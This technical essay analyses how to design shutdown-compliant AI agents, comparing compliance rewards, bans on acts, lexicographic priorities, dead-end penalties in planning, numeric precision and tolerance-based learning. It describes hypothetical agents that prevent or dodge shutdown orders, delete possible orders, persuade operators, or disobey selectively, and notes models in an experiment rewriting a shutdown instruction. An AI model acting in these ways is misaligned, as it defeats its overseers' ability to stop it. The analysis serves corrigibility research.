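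Rules for small risks help only partly. If the agent ignores any risk of failure below 2%, all three first entries become 1, and it leaves the human alone. All three options also pass Barrington's filter when it is set at −0.01, so an agent that then ranks them by work makes the same choice. But in both cases the agent leaves the human alone only because interfering takes time away from work. If it could prevent the order without losing work time, it would, because its expected work would rise from 5 to 10.

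A designer could instead calculate compliance with the chance of each command fixed at one half, whatever the agent does. The first entry is then always 0.9945 in this example, so preventing the order doesn't raise it. The resulting agent resembles the causally indifferent agent that Carey and Everitt describe, which ignores its own influence on the command. To remove the incentive from the work too, the designer would have to fix the chances in the second entry. The agent would then gain nothing by changing the command, but it would have no reason to avoid changing it either.

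### Limits on acts

An agent that values compliance as an outcome values it however it comes about, including by preventing orders. A limit on acts instead rules out certain acts whatever they lead to. If the designer forbids the agent to interfere with the human's decision, the agent in the last example can only leave the human alone and do the 10-task.

The two approaches also differ when one act of disobedience would prevent several others. Suppose the human orders a shutdown now, but the agent could use another hour to repair a fault that would otherwise make it miss five later orders. If it counts ignored orders, staying on adds one and obeying adds five, so strict priority for compliance makes it disobey. A limit on disobeying the present order makes it shut down. Lee-Stronach draws a similar distinction between theories that evaluate the state of the world and theories that evaluate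 a person's own actions. Under a theory of the first kind, someone might be required not to cure headaches if others would then cure more of them.

An agent can satisfy any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, as long as none of them forbids inaction. But "shut down when told to" requires action, and an agent that does nothing may stay on. Prohibitions therefore suit Thornley's requirement not to interfere with the button better than his requirement to shut down, unless the switch works without the agent's help.

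Limits on acts might also avoid the problem of small risks if the agent could be certain what it was doing. Huemer considers this idea for an absolutist version of the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but not always wrong to harm them as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he may know that he doesn't intend to kill them. According to Huemer, Jackson and Smith object that people can't be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks restricting the rule to conscious intentions might answer this objection.

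His more serious objection is that someone can harm a person intentionally without knowing whether that person is innocent. A shutdown agent would be in the same position if it deleted a message that had a 5% chance of being a genuine shutdown order and was otherwise a forgery. It would delete the message on purpose without knowing whether it was an order. The designer must again choose between forbidding any risk of disobedience, forbidding only disobedience that is certain, and setting a probability threshold.

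Forbidding only acts whose purpose is to disobey an order doesn't help either. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot argues that he didn't specifically intend to harm innocent people, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. The rule could likewise allow an agent to delete every message that might interrupt its work, because the agent's plan would work just as well if none of the messages were genuine orders.

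Lee-Stronach points out that absolute prohibitions have another weakness: they don't come in degrees, so they can't be used to weigh one risk against another. If every available act might be forbidden, one with a probability of 10% and another with a probability of 40%, an absolute prohibition gives no reason to choose the safer one, whereas a lexicographic list does.

A designer can reduce the uncertainty by defining the forbidden acts in terms a program can check, such as "never delete a message from this channel" or "never edit the shutdown instruction". Some models in the shutdown experiment rewrote or got around the instruction, and such a check could have caught the rewriting. But it wouldn't stop an agent from persuading the operator never to give the order. A ban on anything that makes a shutdown less likely would cover persuasion, but almost every act has some chance of doing that.

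## Infinite and very large penalties in planning and learning programs

Software that plans routes for robots and vehicles faces the shutdown agent's problem whenever an accident can make the goal unreachable. Planners often model such tasks as stochastic shortest path problems, in which each action has a cost and an uncertain result. The program looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal.

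Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the example of an expedition to Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, so if the climbers assign death an infinite penalty, every route has an infinite expected cost. Infinite costs can also arise when the designer hasn't specified one, because an agent stuck in a dead end keeps adding the cost of actions that lead nowhere. The standard algorithm, value iteration, starts with a guess at each state's cost and repeatedly replaces it with the cost of the best action plus the average guess for the states that may follow. In a dead end the guess rises with every update and never settles.

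An infinite cost for dead ends causes no problem if some policy is certain to avoid them, just as an infinite penalty worked for a shutdown agent with a risk-free option. The estimated costs of dead ends then keep growing while those along the safe route stay finite, so a search that follows the lowest-cost route eventually avoids the dead ends.

### Chance of success first, cost second

When no policy is certain to avoid the dead ends, Kolobov and colleagues first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise cost among the policies that achieve it:

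1. For each state s, compute P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from there. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in a dead end. Elsewhere it is the largest value, over the available actions, of the average P\* of the states that may follow.
2. Remove the dead ends and every action that doesn't achieve P\*(s).
3. Multiply the probability of each move from s to s′ by P\*(s′)/P\*(s). This gives the probability of that move in the runs that reach the goal.
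4. Find the cheapest policy in the new problem with ordinary value iteration. This works because the new problem has no dead ends.

For example, suppose an action leads with equal chances to a state with P\* = 0.9 and a state with P\* = 0.6. Then P\*(s) is 0.75, and the new probabilities are 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. (Step 1 needs a special version of value iteration. If an action leads back to the same state, a probability of 1 satisfies the equation even when the true one is lower.)

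The result is a lexicographic ordering, with the probability of success first and cost second. Alternatively, the planner can assign a finite penalty D to a dead end. In Kolobov and colleagues' example, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner ranks certain success and a 50% chance of success equally.

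If the careful action also has a 1% chance of ending in a dead end, no policy is safe:

| Penalty D | Expected cost of the risky action | Expected cost of the careful action | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.01 | Give up and pay 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.04 | Risky |
| 500 | 251 | 8 | Careful |
| ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | Tie |

The two-step method chooses the careful action, which has a 99% chance of success at cost 3, over one with a 50% chance at cost 1. In the first row, the agent gives up because this model lets it accept a cost of D and stop whenever continuing would cost at least D. A shutdown agent with this rule would stop trying to comply once compliance cost more than D in lost work.

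Kolobov and colleagues state that for any problem, every D above some threshold gives the same best policies as the two-step method. This seems right for the probability of success but not always for cost. Suppose two routes each succeed 90% of the time. The first has a cost of 1 before the risk and 9 more if the agent survives. The second has a cost of 9.5, all before the risk. The expected costs are 9.1 + 0.1D and 9.5 + 0.1D, so the first route is better for any large D. But the two-step method counts only successful runs, which cost 10 on the first route and 9.5 on the second, so it picks the second. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (2017) proposes a criterion that also counts the cost of failed runs, and a large D approaches this criterion.

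Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but they found a suitable value easy to guess. On 21 problems from planning competitions, D = 500 gave a policy that was best under both criteria, and the program ran at least ten times as fast as the two-step method. Raising D to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, but only because extra routines recognised most dead ends immediately. Without these routines the running time rose by orders of magnitude, because a dead end whose only action costs 1 and leads back to itself needs D updates before its estimate reaches D.

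### Trading safety against cost

A small penalty can make failure attractive. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, compare a safe route that costs 20 with a risky one. The risky route reaches the goal 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise hits a dead end after a cost of 5. With D = 10, its expected cost is

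0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19,

so the planner chooses it, although it fails more often and costs more when it succeeds. Here any D above 11.67 would make the safe route cheaper.

Roche and colleagues instead let the operator set a minimum probability of success, and their method minimises the average cost of successful runs only. On 16 test problems, this cost was between 10% and 50% lower on average than under strict priority for success. The averages cover 20 minimums for each problem, including low ones, so part of the reduction comes from accepting more failures. Adding the same minimum to a planner with a finite penalty worked less well. On one problem, a penalty of 100 made success certain whatever the minimum, and a penalty of 50 kept the probability of success at about 94% even when the operator asked for only 15%.

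For a shutdown agent, a failed run is one in which it disobeys, and leaving those runs out of the average would be dangerous. Suppose the agent can always obey, and its work is worth 10 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. If it always obeys, its average is 9. By disobeying whenever the work has gone badly, it can raise the average over obeyed orders to 10 and still meet a minimum compliance rate of 90%.

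In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) derive a formula for choosing the weight. It gives a finite reward for reaching the goal that is large enough to guarantee a chosen probability of success.

### Very large weights on a computer

Since any D above the threshold secures the highest probability of success, a designer might simply pick an enormous one. But computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of leading digits. A 32-bit number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near one billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 64 apart, so 1,000,000,000 + 10 rounds to 1,000,000,000. An agent that gets a reward of γ for obeying would store the following utilities:

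| γ | Obey with the 0-task | Obey with the 4-task | Obey with the 10-task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 10,000,000 | 10,000,004 | 10,000,010 |
| 100 million | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,008 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

At γ = 1 billion, the agent can no longer tell the tasks apart, but it can still tell a 99% chance of obeying from a 50% chance, because 990 million is more than 500 million. It therefore does better than an agent with γ = ∞.

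Writing the weight as a penalty helps only when compliance is certain. If the off switch has a 50% chance of being broken, the expected values of a task worth 10 and a task worth 4 both round to −500,000,000.

In a 64-bit format, the problem doesn't appear until γ is about 10¹⁷. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, a γ of 10,000 makes all three tasks tie. Another 16-bit format, float16, can't hold numbers above 65,504, so a weight of 100,000 becomes ∞. Storing compliance and task utility as separate numbers avoids these problems.

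### Undefined values

Standard floating-point arithmetic includes ∞ and −∞, and gives NaN ("not a number") for both ∞ − ∞ and 0 × ∞. Because of the second result, an infinite penalty can fail even when the agent is certain to obey, the one case where it should work. If such an agent does the 10-task, its expected utility is 1 × 10 + 0 × (−∞). By the usual mathematical convention the second term is 0, but a program that computes the sum directly gets NaN.

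What a maximising routine does with NaN depends on how its programmer wrote it. A simple loop remembers the first option and replaces it whenever a later one has a larger value. Since "larger than" is always false when one side is NaN, a NaN in first place stays there, and a NaN further down never wins. Python's built-in max function works this way, while the argmax function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, always picks the first NaN:

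| Values, in the order listed | Python's max picks | NumPy's argmax picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NaN, 10 | the first | the first |
| 10, NaN | the first | the second |
| −∞, −∞, −∞ | the first | the first |

When all options tie at −∞, the agent does whatever its programmer happened to list first. But some loops start with a "best value so far" of −∞ and look for something larger, so they return no option.

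Infinite penalties also break learning by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. After each attempt, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the result. After a result of −∞, the estimate stays at −∞. An action with a one-in-a-billion risk of this result and one with a one-in-two risk both look safe until it happens, and equally bad afterwards.

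A finite penalty avoids this. In *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Pereira and de Barros (2026) introduce Finite-Penalty Q-learning and a second algorithm that also learns a model of its surroundings. They report that both reliably reached the goal in grid and planning tests with dead ends.

### Learning with a tolerance

Keeping compliance and work in separate layers creates a different problem when the agent has to learn both. Exact ties in compliance are rare, and noise in the agent's estimates breaks the few that exist. The agent therefore needs a tolerance, τ (tau), and treats differences smaller than τ as ties.

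Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of algorithms around this idea. In the simplest, the agent learns a separate set of estimates for each layer. To choose an action, it keeps those whose first-layer estimate is within τ of the best. Among these, it keeps the ones within τ of the best in the second layer, and so on, and then picks at random from what is left. (An earlier algorithm, from 1998, was the same with τ = 0.)

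Skalse and colleagues proved that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, rewards are bounded, it keeps trying every action, and τ is smaller than the gap in value between any two actions. They acknowledge that a designer usually can't know this gap in advance. Taken literally, the condition on τ excludes exact ties, but the second layer matters only when actions tie, so the condition presumably refers to actions with different values.

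For an arbitrary τ, they proved a weaker guarantee that the agent loses at most τ/(1 − δ) in total first-layer reward over the long run, where δ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.99, the loss can reach 0.1. If obeying an order earns 1, a loss of 0.1 is as bad as a 10% chance of ignoring the order. There is a similar bound for the second layer but none for the third or later layers.

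Skalse and colleagues' tests gave mixed results. In a task where the agent balanced a pole on a cart, their Q-learning version earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a large grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward. In a simulation of a busy road junction, every method crashed about as often as a driver acting at random, but still learned to earn more reward. The researchers call this failing gracefully. A shutdown agent that failed this way would keep working and ignore orders to shut down.

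### How a tolerance makes preferences circular

Suppose an agent uses a tolerance of 0.01 to compare three plans:

| Plan | Chance of compliance | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.990 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.982 | 4 |
| Fast | 0.974 | 10 |

The careful and medium plans differ by only 0.008 in compliance, so the agent treats them as tied and prefers the medium plan because it does more work. For the same reason, it prefers the fast plan to the medium one. But the careful and fast plans differ by 0.016, so it prefers the careful plan to the fast one. Its preferences are intransitive, and if it compares plans two at a time, it can cycle through them forever. Philosophical thresholds for risk can cause similar problems.

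Skalse and colleagues' filter doesn't cycle among the plans, because it compares each one with the best available. When all three plans are available, the careful and medium plans pass, and the agent chooses the medium one. Removing the careful plan, which the agent wasn't going to use, lets the fast plan pass too. The agent then switches to the fast plan, and its risk of disobedience rises from 1.8% to 2.6%.

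Rounding each chance to the nearest 0.01 before comparing does give consistent preferences. The chances become 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so the agent chooses the careful plan. But chances of 0.9849 and 0.9851 round to 0.98 and 0.99, although they are almost equal. Skalse and colleagues suggest storing estimates in a low-precision format and using the rounding as the tolerance. Rounding, which erased the task utilities when γ was too large, is useful in the compliance layer.

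*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses the same kind of filter for planning, but its first layer measures the worst single cost in a run instead of the total. If that cost were lateness in shutting down, an agent that had once been 60 seconds late would lose nothing in the first layer by being 60 seconds late again.

### Recent methods for learning priorities

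*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids tuning a tolerance by enforcing the priorities during training. At each step, the program calculates which direction of change to the agent's policy would most improve each objective. Among the directions that don't worsen a higher-priority objective, it then takes the one closest to the best direction for the lowest-priority objective. Suppose compliance improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and work in the direction (−1, 1). The second would reduce compliance, so the program moves in the direction (0, 1), which improves work and leaves compliance unchanged.

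A program that always did this might never improve compliance. The method therefore picks a number N at random at each step and considers only the top N objectives. Qiu and colleagues tested it on a simple map, where the agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million steps, their agent managed all three. Two earlier methods, including one by Skalse and colleagues, earned more reward for the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. So did a version without the random choice of N.

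The method's convergence guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The theorem limits the size of each step in proportion to how fast every objective improves. In the example, compliance doesn't improve in the direction (0, 1), so the theorem, taken literally, allows no step. The method also assumes that the order of priorities never changes.

Lower layers can be harder to learn than higher ones. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward an algorithm loses in each layer while it learns which options are best. For layer i, the limit contains the factor 1 + w + … + wⁱ⁻¹, which reflects the priority order. If w = 2, the factor is 1 for the first layer, 7 for the third and 31 for the fifth. If w = 0, it is 1 for every layer.

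Other designs use a simple order of priorities. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) minimises the expected number of broken norms first and maximises its ordinary reward last.

Some rewards that researchers call lexicographic don't preserve lexicographic order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea passes at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it passes on the whole checklist. If each passed item counts as 1, an idea that passes all nine gets a reward of 5, while one that fails two primary items but passes everything else gets 7.
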